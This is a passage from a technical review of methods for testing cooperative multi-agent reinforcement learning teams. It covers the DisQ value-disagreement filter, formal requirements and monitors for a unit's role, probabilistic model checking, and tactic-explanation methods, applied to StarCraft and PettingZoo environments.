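| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

DisQ did best in Speaker Listener. With separate networks, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The mean return fell by 57 per cent, from −48.07 to −75.48. The paper's text gives 36.2 per cent as the largest fall, but that figure is for the shared network.

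The filter also skips many dangerous configurations. In Speaker Listener with a shared network, random testing with DisQ ran 14 per cent of the configurations and found about 31 per cent as many failures as random testing without it. The filter is therefore useful when episodes take a lot of time or compute, but it is a poor choice if the tester needs to find every kind of failure.

The experiment covered 16 trained teams, counting each size of Simple Spread team separately. Adding DisQ to random testing clearly raised the failure rate for ten teams and clearly lowered it for one. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate for eight teams and lowered it for the other eight, although some of these differences were tiny. These results are fairly good evidence that DisQ improves random testing, but little evidence that it generally improves genetic search.

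DisQ did worse than chance on one team, the three-unit Simple Spread team with a shared network. For that team, configurations with a gap were safer than average, and the filter also ruined a genetic search that had been working well. Poor value estimates may be the cause. In another experiment, Gross and colleagues tested two-unit teams with a shared network at different stages of training. Random testing with DisQ found failures at a rate of 2.7 per cent after 10 million training steps and 7.7 per cent after 100 million. This improvement is uncertain, because the main comparison also included a two-unit team trained for 100 million steps, and its rate was 5.5 per cent. The 25 repetitions repeated only the testing, so they don't show how much the results vary between trained teams.

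In Coin Collector with a shared network, the genetic search with DisQ raised the mean return from 21.41 to 27.55 and the failure rate from 8.6 to 25.0 per cent. Both can rise if the selected episodes are more extreme in both directions. For example, if 9 per cent of random episodes score 5 and the rest score 23, the mean is about 21.4. If 25 per cent of selected episodes score 5 and the rest score 35, the mean is 27.5. A tester who looked only at the mean would conclude that the search had found easier configurations. Genetic search without DisQ also raised both figures, but by less, so the DisQ filter can't be the only cause.

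### The knight and the wizard

Knight Wizard Zombies is the closest of the four games to the medic example. A knight and a wizard defend a grid against three zombies, which move randomly towards the far side. The knight can attack a zombie on its own square. The wizard can heal the knight, but each heal uses some of a limited supply of mana. A zombie that shares a square with either unit can attack it, with a certain probability of success. Gross and colleagues expect the knight to approach the zombies and the wizard to keep away from them and heal at the right moments. The team reward includes points for defeated zombies and, unlike SMAC's default reward, for successful healing.

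The game ends when either unit runs out of health or a zombie gets across. Every recorded episode ended in one of these defeats, so counting every defeat as a failure would give every method a failure rate of 100 per cent. A "failure" here is therefore an unusually bad defeat.

No method changed the mean return by more than 0.3 per cent, and no method's failure rate differed from that of random testing by more than chance could explain. Gross and colleagues say this is because the wizard has little useful to do at the start, so early cooperation hardly affects the result. The units' starting positions accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variance in return, compared with 7.0 per cent in two-unit Simple Spread. Making the best possible use of these positions would reduce the typical error in predicting the return by only 0.2 per cent.

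This explains why the genetic search failed, but it explains DisQ's results less fully, because the units' Q-values depend on everything they observe at the start, probably including the zombies' positions.

Gross and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by recording D at every step in another 5,000 episodes per team. No gap appeared at any point in 85.4 per cent of the failures with a shared network and 62.8 per cent of those with separate networks. By definition, about 10 per cent of all episodes start with a gap, and the share among failures was only 10.7 per cent with a shared network and 6.0 per cent with separate networks. A gap at the start therefore did not help predict a bad defeat.

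The cause of the failures in these episodes is unknown. The wizard may have wandered into the zombies, or the knight may have been unlucky. Gross and colleagues did not count how often the wizard came too close or missed a chance to heal, so their results don't show how often it left its role.

### When units should disagree

A shared reward implies equal estimates only if the units have the same information. A unit's correct estimate is an average over all the situations that fit what it has observed, so two units with different observations can have different estimates that are both correct.

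This is a serious problem in Speaker Listener, where DisQ did best. According to the source code of *Simple Speaker Listener* in PettingZoo, a library of multi-unit environments, the speaker observes only the goal's colour. The listener observes the positions of the three landmarks but not which one is the goal, and it has no message at the start. At every step, the team's reward is minus the square of the listener's distance from the goal.

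Suppose the listener's correct estimate is −10 when all the landmarks are close to it and −90 when they are far away. The speaker can't tell these layouts apart, so its estimate is −40 in both. When the landmarks are far away, the two estimates differ by 50 points although neither unit has made a mistake.

At the start, the speaker has only three possible observations, one for each colour, so its maximal Q-value can take only three values, and nearly all the variation in D must come from the listener's estimate. DisQ may therefore have worked here mainly by selecting layouts to which the listener alone already gave low values. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) found that a single agent's Q-values were lower in states where it went on to fail than in states where it succeeded. A tester could instead just run the configurations in which the listener's estimate is lowest. Gross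 and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether comparing the two units added anything.

They found that the listener finished closest to a wrong landmark in about 99 per cent of failures and 64 per cent of other episodes, and they take this as evidence that low returns go together with poor coordination. But failures are only 5 per cent of episodes, so the overall rate is about 66 per cent, and a listener that ignored the speaker completely would finish closest to a wrong landmark two times in three. Apparently neither trained pair had learned to communicate, so these failures can hardly be rare breakdowns in learned cooperation.

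PettingZoo's *Simple Spread* is a fairer test of the idea because all units have the same information at the start, so a gap means that at least one estimate is wrong. Each unit observes its own position and the relative positions of every landmark and teammate, and all units are initially stationary. With separate networks, random testing with DisQ raised the failure rate for all five team sizes, from 5.0 per cent to between 6.6 and 8.5. Larger gaps also went with lower returns. When Gross and colleagues raised the threshold in steps for the two-unit team, the mean return of the selected episodes fell at every step. The effects are real but modest, since more than nine in ten of the selected episodes were still not failures.

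Gross and colleagues also tested whether DisQ needs a shared reward by increasing the weight of each unit's penalty for its own collisions. But they used only two units, and when two units collide, each loses 1 point. Both units therefore received the same reward at every setting, so the experiment couldn't show whether DisQ works without a shared reward.

### When units agree and are still wrong

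Researchers already use disagreement as a warning signal for single agents. They train several networks (an ensemble) on the same task and treat a wide spread in their estimates as a sign of unfamiliar input. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the spread in Q-values for robot skills such as picking and pushing was about ten times larger on unfamiliar inputs, which made it easy to set a threshold for each skill. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) describe disagreement as a stand-in for the model's uncertainty but warn that it isn't a calibrated probability.

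Agreement is weaker evidence still, because all the networks may make the same mistake. A formula in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) helps to show why. The paper uses it to argue that a wide spread points to an unfamiliar environment, and it treats agreement as a sign of familiar conditions. But the formula also has a term for a mistake that all the networks share. If the estimates have mean m and variance v, and the true value is G, then

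average squared error = (m − G)² + v.

Disagreement measures only v, which can be a small part of the error, as one of Gross and colleagues' examples shows. Two units estimated a return of around −40 and differed by 4.5, which was above the threshold of 3.79. The episode's return was −83.07. Each estimate was 2.25 from their mean, so v was about 5, while (m − G)² was about 1,850. Discounting may account for part of the shortfall, since Q-values include it and the episode's return did not. Even so, both units overestimated the return by much more than their estimates differed. Gross and colleagues say that the gap between the estimates helps to explain why the episode failed, but it better explains why DisQ selected the episode.

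The units can also agree because their estimates are accurate. Suppose the medic and two soldiers have learned the decoy tactic well, and each correctly estimates a return of 347. D is then zero, and DisQ skips the configuration. If the same three units start far apart and estimate returns of 120, 90 and 60, D is 120 and DisQ probably runs the episode. The better a team has learned a tactic, the less likely DisQ is to select configurations that lead to it.

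In a very rare configuration, the estimates might still be poor enough to create a gap. DisQ would then run the episode, and an oracle based on the medic's position, like the one in the previous section, could flag it. Gross and colleagues point out that testers can change the oracle without changing the selection method.

### Low returns and collisions

Gross and colleagues also counted collisions in two-unit Simple Spread, because a low return alone doesn't identify a coordination failure. With a shared network, units collided in 22.1 per cent of failures and 15.9 per cent of other episodes. With separate networks, the figures were 47.6 and 21.7 per cent.

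Collisions are therefore more common in failures. But because only 5 per cent of all episodes counted as failures, anyone using this oracle to find collisions would miss about 93 per cent of the episodes with a collision when the network was shared, and about 90 per cent when the networks were separate.

The reward may be the reason. Gross and colleagues state that their environments penalise collisions. But the mean returns in their main comparison match those they report for a fully shared reward, and according to PettingZoo's documentation, that setting gives collisions no weight. If they used it, their test bed had a specification gap, because the reward did not penalise the collisions it was meant to.

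*Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends more direct measures of how well units work together, such as how often they choose the same task or get in each other's way, how many joint tasks they complete, how they divide useful work, and how much time they spend idle. In Simple Spread, a tester could count the episodes in which two units go to the same landmark and leave another uncovered. This count would identify poor coordination better than the return does, although one badly trained unit could still be the cause.

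### Monitoring the gap during an episode

DisQ calculates the gap only at the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. In two-unit Simple Spread with separate networks, 22.3 per cent of failures had a gap at the start, and another 59.5 per cent developed one during the episode. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring D throughout, so that a tester can stop an episode early or decide which episodes to examine.

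The reported figures link disagreement between value estimates to failures only when the units have separate networks. In Simple Spread, a gap appeared at some point in 81.8 per cent of failures and 37.6 per cent of other episodes. In Knight Wizard Zombies, it appeared in 37.2 per cent of failures and 16.9 per cent of other episodes. With shared networks, gaps were about equally common in failures and other episodes. This makes sense because units that share a network use the same weights, so their estimates differ only because their observations do.

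Monitoring would also produce many false alarms. In the 5,000 Simple Spread episodes with separate networks, a gap appeared in 238 failures and about 1,770 other episodes, so monitoring would have raised more than seven false alarms for each failure it caught. A higher threshold would probably help, since Gross and colleagues set theirs using only starting states, and D has many more chances to exceed it over a whole episode. But monitoring loses the main advantage of DisQ, which can reject a configuration without running it.

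### Teams that DisQ cannot test

DisQ needs a separate estimate of the team's return from each unit, which many popular algorithms don't provide. Basic policy gradient methods output only action probabilities, and two units can each choose their preferred action 90 per cent of the time even if their expected returns differ widely. MAPPO trains a value function, but the units normally share it, so D would always be zero. COMA also has a single value network, for the team's joint action.

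MADDPG, a method for continuous actions such as steering, gives each unit its own value network. That network scores the whole team's joint action, so a unit's highest Q-value is hard to calculate. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the networks' scores for the joint action the team would take, but they have not tested this.

The exclusions don't include QMIX or value decomposition networks, although DisQ is unsuitable for both. In both methods, the units' separate scores, which *Weighted QMIX* (2020) calls "utilities", are only components of the team's estimate. If a value decomposition network adds scores of 70 and 30 to estimate a return of 100, D is 40 even though there is only one estimate of the return. DisQ therefore can't test most of the StarCraft teams described earlier, which learned with QMIX, MAPPO or COMA. It could test those that learned by independent Q-learning.

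Testers also need access to the Q-values, which developers have for their own teams. A customer who buys a finished team may see only its actions. The customer could train new value networks on that behaviour and compare those instead, but Gross and colleagues consider this impractical.

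## How can a unit's role be written as a requirement and checked?

"The medic should heal" is too vague for a program to check. It leaves open whether the medic may fly past the soldiers when nobody is hurt, and what it should do when it can no longer heal. A testable requirement refers only to things that a program can read from the states and actions of an episode. For the medic, it could be:

*If a wounded soldier is in healing range, the medic has energy for a heal and no listed exception holds, the medic must not enter enemy range.*

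The designers still have to define the terms. "Wounded" might mean below 70 per cent health, and "enemy range" might mean the area where a living enemy could hit the medic. "Enter" should mean that the medic's own move took it into that area. Otherwise a medic that hovers in one place would break the rule whenever an enemy walked up to it.

### What each clause changes

A rule can err by flagging an episode the designers would accept (a false alarm) or passing one they would object to (a miss). Suppose the designers watch 1,000 recorded episodes and object to the medic's behaviour in 40 of them. The invented figures below show how the rule might perform as the designers add clauses.

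| Version of the rule | Bad episodes flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic must not enter enemy range | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| Applies only if a wounded soldier is in healing range | 33 | 62 | 7 |
| Applies only if the medic also has energy | 31 | 49 | 9 |
| Exception if the wounded soldier is itself in enemy range | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Same exception, but only if the medic stays behind that soldier | 30 | 14 | 10 |

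The first clause removes the false alarms in which everyone was healthy. It also opens a loophole, because a medic can leave its soldiers first and enter enemy range later, when no wounded soldier is near enough to heal. The designers could close it by applying the rule if a wounded soldier was in healing range at any time in the last ten steps.

The energy clause excuses a medic that can't heal anyway, which may be acceptable in StarCraft but not for a rescue service's only drone.

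The exception in the fourth row allows most of the behaviour that the rule was meant to catch, because the decoy behaviour appears when the soldiers are badly hurt and the enemy is close, which is exactly when the exception applies. A medic does sometimes have to enter enemy range to reach a wounded soldier, so the narrower version in the last row still lets the medic help a soldier under fire, but not fly out in front of that soldier.

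Testers can count false alarms and misses, but they shouldn't choose the exceptions alone. Whether a medic without energy may serve as a decoy depends on what the medic is worth, so the people who would bear its loss have to decide. The exceptions, like the rest of the requirement, should be set before testing starts.

### Hand-written tests

The simplest way to use the rule is to set up a situation by hand and check what the medic does. A tester might place a soldier with 40 per cent health beside the medic, put an enemy just out of range, run the policy for ten steps, and then repeat the test with the enemy in other positions. Some tests need no agreed right answer. For example, swapping the identifying numbers of two otherwise identical Marines shouldn't change where the medic flies.

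In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) tried this approach on an agent that plans ahead. They adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software against rules that people write for its output. Their agent played Tug-of-War, a game built on the StarCraft II engine in which each player buys buildings that produce soldiers, who then march and fight automatically. Before each purchase, the agent looked two moves ahead, predicting how the game would develop after various moves by both sides.

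The researchers stored these predictions in a database and searched it for impossible ones, using three kinds of rule:

- A *static state rule* checks one predicted state. For example, there can be no troops of a type that no building produces.
- A *transition rule* compares a state with the one that follows it. The health of a base can never rise, for instance.
- A *symmetry rule* compares a prediction with its mirror image. If the two lanes of the map are swapped, the prediction should be swapped too.

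The agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against several opponents. Its developers examined one game it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. The health of one enemy base rose by more than a small tolerance in 26,540 of them. At the last decision before the defeat, about one predicted state in six contained Immortals, a type of soldier, although the agent had no building to produce them. The same mistake occurred only twice in the whole game with Banelings, which the agent bought more often. The developers suspect the agent had too little experience with Immortals.

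Seven graduate students who had never used the system then took a half-hour tutorial and wrote 126 rules of their own in two-hour sessions. Of these, 98 followed from the game's logic, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. The students wrote about two thirds of the usable rules without adapting examples they had been given. One student wrote 41 usable rules on a narrow range of topics, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the 15 topics the researchers identified.

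These results suggest that people can learn to write useful rules quickly, although about one rule in eight was wrong. They don't show how much the mistaken predictions mattered, since the agent might have made the same purchases even if the predictions had been correct. The method also needs an agent that plans with states people can read. The StarCraft teams in earlier sections don't plan this way, so their testers can check only what the units do.

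### A monitor for recorded episodes

A monitor is a program that reads an episode step by step and reports each violation. The medic's monitor has to store whether the medic was in enemy range one step earlier and when a wounded soldier was last close enough to heal. Testers can use it as the oracle in an automated search, in place of the crude rule that flagged any medic in front of the soldiers. It can also record how far into enemy range the medic flew, and the search can use that distance as a graded score.

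The monitor should read the full state from the simulator, because the medic's own observations may leave out an enemy. A separate check of whether the medic had information about that enemy helps to find the cause of a violation.

A sampled test that finds no violations can still miss ones that are rare or that occur only in configurations the tester never ran. Designers can also have a monitor block forbidden moves while the policy acts, but this corrects the team's behaviour rather than testing it.

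### Proving something about a single decision

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case in a defined set rather than only a sample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes between methods that check one decision at a time and methods that follow the policy over many steps.

To check a single decision, the tester specifies a set of observations and a forbidden action. The set might contain every observation in which a soldier beside the medic has between 10 and 70 per cent health, the medic has energy, and an enemy is just out of range ahead. The forbidden action is "move forward". A solver then calculates bounds on the network's score for each action across the set. If "move forward" always scores lower than some other action, the policy never chooses it there. If the bounds are too loose to tell,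 the solver splits the set into smaller ones and checks each one. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

This check doesn't need a model of the game, but it can't show whether the medic will ever receive those observations or how likely the medic is to break the rule during a battle.

### Calculating the risk over a whole episode

*Probabilistic model checking* can answer the second question. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used to examine a maintenance policy for three bridges, applies it to trained policies. For the medic's team, the procedure would be:

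1. The testers write a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for systems that involve chance. The model lists the variables, such as positions and health, and the probability of each result of an action.
2. The program takes the starting state, looks up the trained policy's action there, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It does the same for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states linked by probabilities. It contains no open choices because the policy has settled them all.
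3. The program attaches the label "violation" to every state in which the medic has just broken the rule. Since "enter" compares two steps, the model needs an extra variable that records whether the medic was in enemy range one step earlier.
4. A model checker calculates the probability of ever reaching a state with that label.

The last step solves a set of equations. Suppose that in state A the medic is healing behind the soldiers. At the next step, the team wins with probability 0.5, nothing changes with probability 0.3, and the enemy closes in with probability 0.2, which leads to state B. In state B, the policy sends the medic forward. It enters enemy range with probability 0.6, and otherwise the last enemy dies first and the team wins. If a and b are the probabilities of a violation from A and B, then

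b = 0.6 and a = 0.3a + 0.2b,

which gives a = 0.12/0.7, or about 17 per cent. This is exact for the model, and it includes unlikely battles in which the team stays in state A for a hundred steps.

Testers write the limit in *probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. For the medic, the formula could be

P≤0.01 [ F violation ].

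F means "eventually", so the formula allows the medic to break the rule in at most 1 per cent of episodes, a requirement that the team in this example fails.

### Why the starting state matters

Suppose now that a rare configuration starts 0.002 of all episodes and leads to a violation with probability 0.9, and that no other start ever does. If the model draws its starting state from the normal distribution, the overall risk is

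0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018,

well within the limit of 0.01. If the model starts in the rare configuration, the risk is 0.9, which is 90 times the limit. The policy and the formula are the same in both cases. An exact calculation can therefore hide a rare failure just as an average score does.

Testers have to check that the risk is at most 0.01 from every starting configuration the designers allow. This takes little extra calculation once the Markov chain includes all those configurations, because the equations give a probability for every state. An overall limit on risk is still useful as a second requirement.

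Published studies often report the average over starts. In the bridge study, each bridge begins in one of three equally likely conditions, so there are 27 equally likely starts. Under the trained policy, the average probability that a bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55 per cent. The average would be the same if one start had a risk of 96 per cent and the other 26 had none. The real differences are probably much smaller, but they can't be worked out from the average. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) also averages over starts, weighted by how often patients arrive in each condition. This is sensible for describing a whole hospital, but it doesn't give the risk for a particular kind of patient.

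Some starts may be dangerous whatever the policy does. If the full model is small enough, a model checker can test for this by calculating the best and worst results any policy could achieve. In the sepsis model, survival ranges from 63.3 to 87.5 per cent. The trained policy reaches the maximum, as expected given that a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one during training. In the bridge model, the lowest possible risk of failure is zero, so the 3.55 per cent risk comes from the policy. Testers could make the same comparison from each of the medic's starts before attributing failures to the policy.

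Both 2026 studies also label states by their features or by the action the policy chooses there. With such labels, a formula could refer directly to a medic that moves forward while a soldier beside it is wounded. But both studies concern a single decision-maker, and the bridge study uses invented probabilities of deterioration.

### Several players that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended COOL-MC to several trained players. An extra variable in the model records whose turn it is, and the program looks up the next action in that player's policy. The table shows some of the results.

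| Game | Event | Probability | States in the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, full health | Player 1 wins | No result | – | Over 24 hours |
| Pokémon battle, 20 health points | Player 1 uses its last healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 seconds |
| Pokémon battle, 5 health points | Player 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 seconds |
| Coin collection, three players | Players collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 seconds |
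| Choice between two gambles, 100 players | Player 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 seconds |

The potion query is the closest to a question about a unit's role. Checking the same battle without fixing the policies ran out of memory at 31.5 million states, so using the trained policies made the problem thousands of times smaller. In the gambling game, the method handled more than 100 players, while the ordinary approach failed at 24. But the chain for 100 players had only 100 states, so this is weak evidence that the method would work for a large battle. The players also had separate rewards and were not trained as a team.

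### What makes a battle harder

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of units, a problem known as *state explosion*. The MMM2 battle from earlier sections has 22 units. If each unit can be in any of 32 × 32 cells and have any of ten health levels, there are about 10⁸⁸ possible states. A trained team would reach only a tiny fraction of these, but chance events in each exchange of fire would still produce far too many states to list.

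Units in a battle also move simultaneously. If the model moves them one at a time, the soldiers can respond to a medic that has already moved, and two robots that would collide in a doorway may pass through one after the other. The program can avoid this by collecting every unit's action before it changes the state. This is simple if each policy always picks the same action in a given state. If ten units each choose at random between two actions, there are 1,024 combinations at every step. Gross's method avoids the extra branches by always taking the most probable action, but this changes the behaviour of a policy that acts at random. For example, two robots that would eventually get past each other by chance might stay stuck forever in the model.

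Partial observation is easier to handle, because the program can compute each unit's observations from the full state. Memory is harder, because units in cooperative teams often have networks that store information from earlier observations, so the same positions can lead to different actions. Each distinct memory then needs its own state, and COOL-MC doesn't support such policies directly.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses sampling instead. For a given observation, the method collects memories that the trained policy could plausibly have and estimates how many of them lead to a forbidden action, with a stated margin of error. It checks each unit separately and reports the highest figure, which can understate the risk for the whole team. If each of ten units independently had a 0.8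 per cent chance of breaking a rule, the highest figure would be 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one unit breaks it would be 7.7 per cent.

Some requirements can't be divided among the units. For example, if at least one of two medics must stay with the soldiers, either may leave, but not both. Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when separate checks are enough for a team.

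### Larger teams

The closest published attempt to check a learned team's roles is probably Farooq and Iqbal's *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). They trained teams of three, five and seven simulated drones to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones had a limited view and sent each other messages.

Farooq and Iqbal first trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, which makes it easier to translate into PRISM than a network. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. To keep the models small, they then checked for collisions between one pair of drones at a time, used recorded behaviour to represent the other drones, and added up the risks of all the pairs. The checks took 18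 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, when the models had 9.87 million states.

The team of five drones met 16 of 18 requirements. Its calculated collision risk was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit, and 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks gave 0.2 per cent. One of the two requirements it failed was about roles. The drones had to "differentiate" in at least 75 per cent of episodes, and did so in 68.8 per cent. All the drones were of the same type, and they counted as differentiated if one was more than twice as far from a target as another. The requirement therefore measured how spread out the drones were and did not check whether any of them did a particular job.

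This method can miss errors in rare configurations. The trees learned from 1,000 episodes, in which a one-in-500 start would appear about twice. A tree could imitate the network wrongly in every such episode and still agree with it 97.9 per cent of the time overall. Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for the largest effect such disagreements could have, but over 200 steps its upper limit on risk exceeds 100 per cent, so they rely on the simulations instead. The simulations average over random starts, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't cover unusual ones, such as drones clustered together, though testers can repeat the check with different starts.

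The margin for seven drones is also less secure than they suggest. The calculated collision risk is 0.41 per cent, and they put the worst-case error from the recorded behaviour at 1.68 percentage points. The total is 2.09 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent limit, though they describe it as well below. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the true risk is acceptable, but it probably is, because the simulations gave 0.38 per cent.

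### When the model is wrong

A model checker's result applies to the model, which may differ from the environment where the team will work. Small differences can matter a lot, as they did for the narrow-passage team that Michalski and colleagues moved from SMAClite to the original SMAC. A PRISM model of the same battle would have to be much simpler than either version. If it assumed that enemies always march towards a point, its results would also be little evidence of how the team would perform against a human opponent.

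Testers can check some of this by taking a sequence of states that leads to a violation in the model and running the full simulator from the same starting configuration. If the medic flies ahead there too, the testers have found a real failure, however crude the model was. If it doesn't in repeated runs, the model probably differs from the simulator in a way that matters, and a pass from the same model deserves less trust.

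## Do explanations of learned tactics reveal a unit acting outside its role?

Unlike the checks in the previous section, explanation methods don't need a written requirement. They use recorded episodes to describe a trained team's tactics, and a person can compare that description with what the designers wanted. A designer who hadn't thought to forbid the medic from flying ahead of the soldiers could discover this way that it sometimes does.

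But a description is shorter than the recordings because it omits details, and a rare act by a single unit is an obvious detail to omit. Whether the act appears in the description depends on how each method groups, averages and filters the episodes.

### Keeping only what several units do

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, turn a team's episodes into a short list of joint moves. They trained teams with QMIX and recorded 1,000 episodes in each of four scenarios. In one of them, four siege tanks fight their way to a target in StarCraft II. The method has four steps:

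1. It stores every event, meaning what each unit did at one time step, in a memory network.
2. It groups similar episodes into patterns. The 1,000 tank battles became 48 patterns.
3. It divides the battle into intervals, three steps long in this scenario, and averages the events in each one so that the dominant actions stand out.
4. It keeps only the actions that at least M units perform in an interval, and merges neighbouring intervals that have the same actions. Wai and colleagues set M to 2.

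The explanation of the tanks' tactics is easy to follow. The tanks back away from the enemy, spread out, advance at step 10, and then all fire at one enemy at a time.

A brief diversion could disappear at any of the last three steps. Two episodes can share a pattern if their similarity is only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a battle that is ordinary except for a few steps would probably join an ordinary pattern. A dash that lasts one step has little weight in a three-step average. The final filter removes lone acts on purpose, as this invented battle with three soldiers and a medic shows:

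| Steps | Soldier A | Soldier B | Soldier C | Medic | Kept when M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move east | Move east | Move east | Move east | Move east |
| 4–6 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Heal soldier A | Attack enemy 1 |
| 7–9 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Move east, into enemy range | Attack enemy 1 |
| 10–12 | Attack enemy 2 | Attack enemy 2 | Attack enemy 2 | Dead | Attack enemy 2 |

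The last column shows neither the medic fleeing nor the medic healing. The healing is missing because a team with one medic never has two units healing at once. The explanation therefore shows neither the medic's usual role nor its departure from it. If only one soldier were left in the battle, everything it did from then on would be missing too.

Setting M to 1 would keep the medic's move, but MEASE's filter records how many units perform an action, not which ones, so "one unit moves east" could also refer to a soldier. Wai and colleagues define their method for homogeneous units, which suits four identical tanks. For a mixed team, a tester would have to record each unit's type and apply the filter to each type separately.

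The filter may not always work as described. In another scenario, three units balance a ball on a platform. One interval of the published explanation lists three different actions, even though three units are too few for two to perform each one.

### What a matching win rate shows

Wai and colleagues tested their explanation by using it as a script. The tanks carried out the listed moves in ten runs of 1,000 battles and won 93.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the trained policy. When the researchers removed the moves that spread the tanks out, the win rate fell to 19.8 per cent. These results are good evidence that the explanation includes the moves that usually win this battle.

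A matching win rate is not evidence that the explanation preserves rare behaviour. In the earlier example, the medic raises the team's chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.96 by flying ahead. If it does this in one battle in 500, a script that leaves out the behaviour lowers the overall win rate by only 0.012 percentage points, far less than the half-point difference that Wai and colleagues treat as a match.

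The tank battles also vary little from one episode to the next, so a fixed script can win them. Ellis and colleagues similarly found that teams without observations could win on some SMAC maps. Because a script gives the same orders every time, it can't describe a medic that flies ahead only when the soldiers start the battle badly hurt.

### Rare states and rare tactics

In *SAT-RTS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse states and actions separately. Their method is more likely to keep a rare state than a rare action. They recorded 8,100 SMAC battles between equal armies of four or eight units.

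To compare two states, the program pairs each army's units in one state with that army's units in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. A new state joins an existing cluster if it is close enough to the state at the cluster's centre. Otherwise it starts its own cluster, however rare it is. If a unit is missing from one state, the program adds a very distant imaginary unit in its place, so states with different numbers of survivors end up in different clusters. A second round of clustering separates states by the units' health.

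The comparison ignores unit types, so it can miss a medic that has taken a soldier's position. Suppose a soldier usually stands four squares from the enemy and the medic ten, both with the same health. If they swap places, the program pairs the medic in each state with the soldier in the other, calculates a distance of zero and puts both states in the same cluster. Testers could prevent this by allowing pairs only between units of the same type.

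For actions, the program looks for sequences that recur across battles and drops those below a minimum frequency. Written rules then label the remaining sequences, for example as a "feint" or "sacrificial feint". A rare state can therefore keep its own cluster while the unusual actions that led to it get no label. Each recorded action is a script for the whole team, such as concentrating fire on the nearest enemy, so a single unit's behaviour appears only if it is part of a script.

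Bai and colleagues compare the average return of each tactic in each state. From the opening state of one of their four-unit battles, teams with no obvious tactic had a return of zero. Attacking the nearest or weakest enemies gave the highest return, and adding a feint still gave a fairly high one. A feint that sacrificed units gave "insignificant returns".

This suggests that sacrificing units wasn't worthwhile in that battle, but the teams also differed in how their units worked together. Teams that used the ordinary feint switched between acting independently, in local groups and as one body, while those that sacrificed units switched only between the last two. This difference may explain part of the result, because an ordinary feint with the same two modes also did badly from the opening state in an eight-unit battle.

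The labels would be more useful than the returns for finding the decoy medic. A high return would make the medic's flight look like a good tactic, whereas the label "sacrificial feint" would at least show the designers that a unit was being sent to die, though they would still have to watch the battle to find out which one.

They could also overlook the label in the diagram that Bai and colleagues use. Each combination of state and tactic is a rectangle whose area shows how often it occurred. Their example battles have about 17 actions each, so a diversion lasting one action in one battle out of 500 would fill 1/8,500 of the diagram. On a diagram 20 by 10 centimetres, that is a square about 1.5 millimetres wide. A table sorted by label would avoid this.

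### Aircraft that turned away

An older study, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to detecting a role diversion. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) trained an agent to command a small StarCraft II army that had to destroy an enemy command centre. The army starts with infantry and can capture a factory to gain siege tanks, or a starport to gain attack aircraft called Banshees. Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the command centre's guards can't shoot at them. The agent gives one order to each unit type, which every unit of that type follows.

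Their method, interestingness analysis, calculates several measures at every step that might make a person want to look more closely. One is *Confidence*:

C = 1 − 2J, with J = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)/log n.

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the policy assigns to the n possible orders. Confidence is 1 if the policy is certain of one order and −1 if all orders are equally likely. For four orders with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is −0.36. The program calculates Confidence separately for each unit type. Another measure, *Value*, is the agent's estimate of its future return, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in any episode is −1 and the highest is 1.

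Sequeira and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes, in which the agent destroyed the command centre 36 per cent of the time. They then grouped the episodes by how the measures changed over time. The seven groups differed clearly according to which reinforcements the army received:

| Reinforcements | Number of groups | Mean Value | Mean Confidence | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banshees | 2 | 0.00 and 0.04 | 0.72 and 0.36 | The aircraft attack the command centre |
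| Siege tanks | 3 | −0.71 to −0.65 | −0.37 to −0.25 | The army captures a building, and then the remaining units wander |
| Neither | 2 | −0.48 and −0.39 | 0.03 and 0.31 | The infantry attack, often unsuccessfully |

The army seldom received Banshees, so an average over all episodes would mostly describe how the agent behaves without them.

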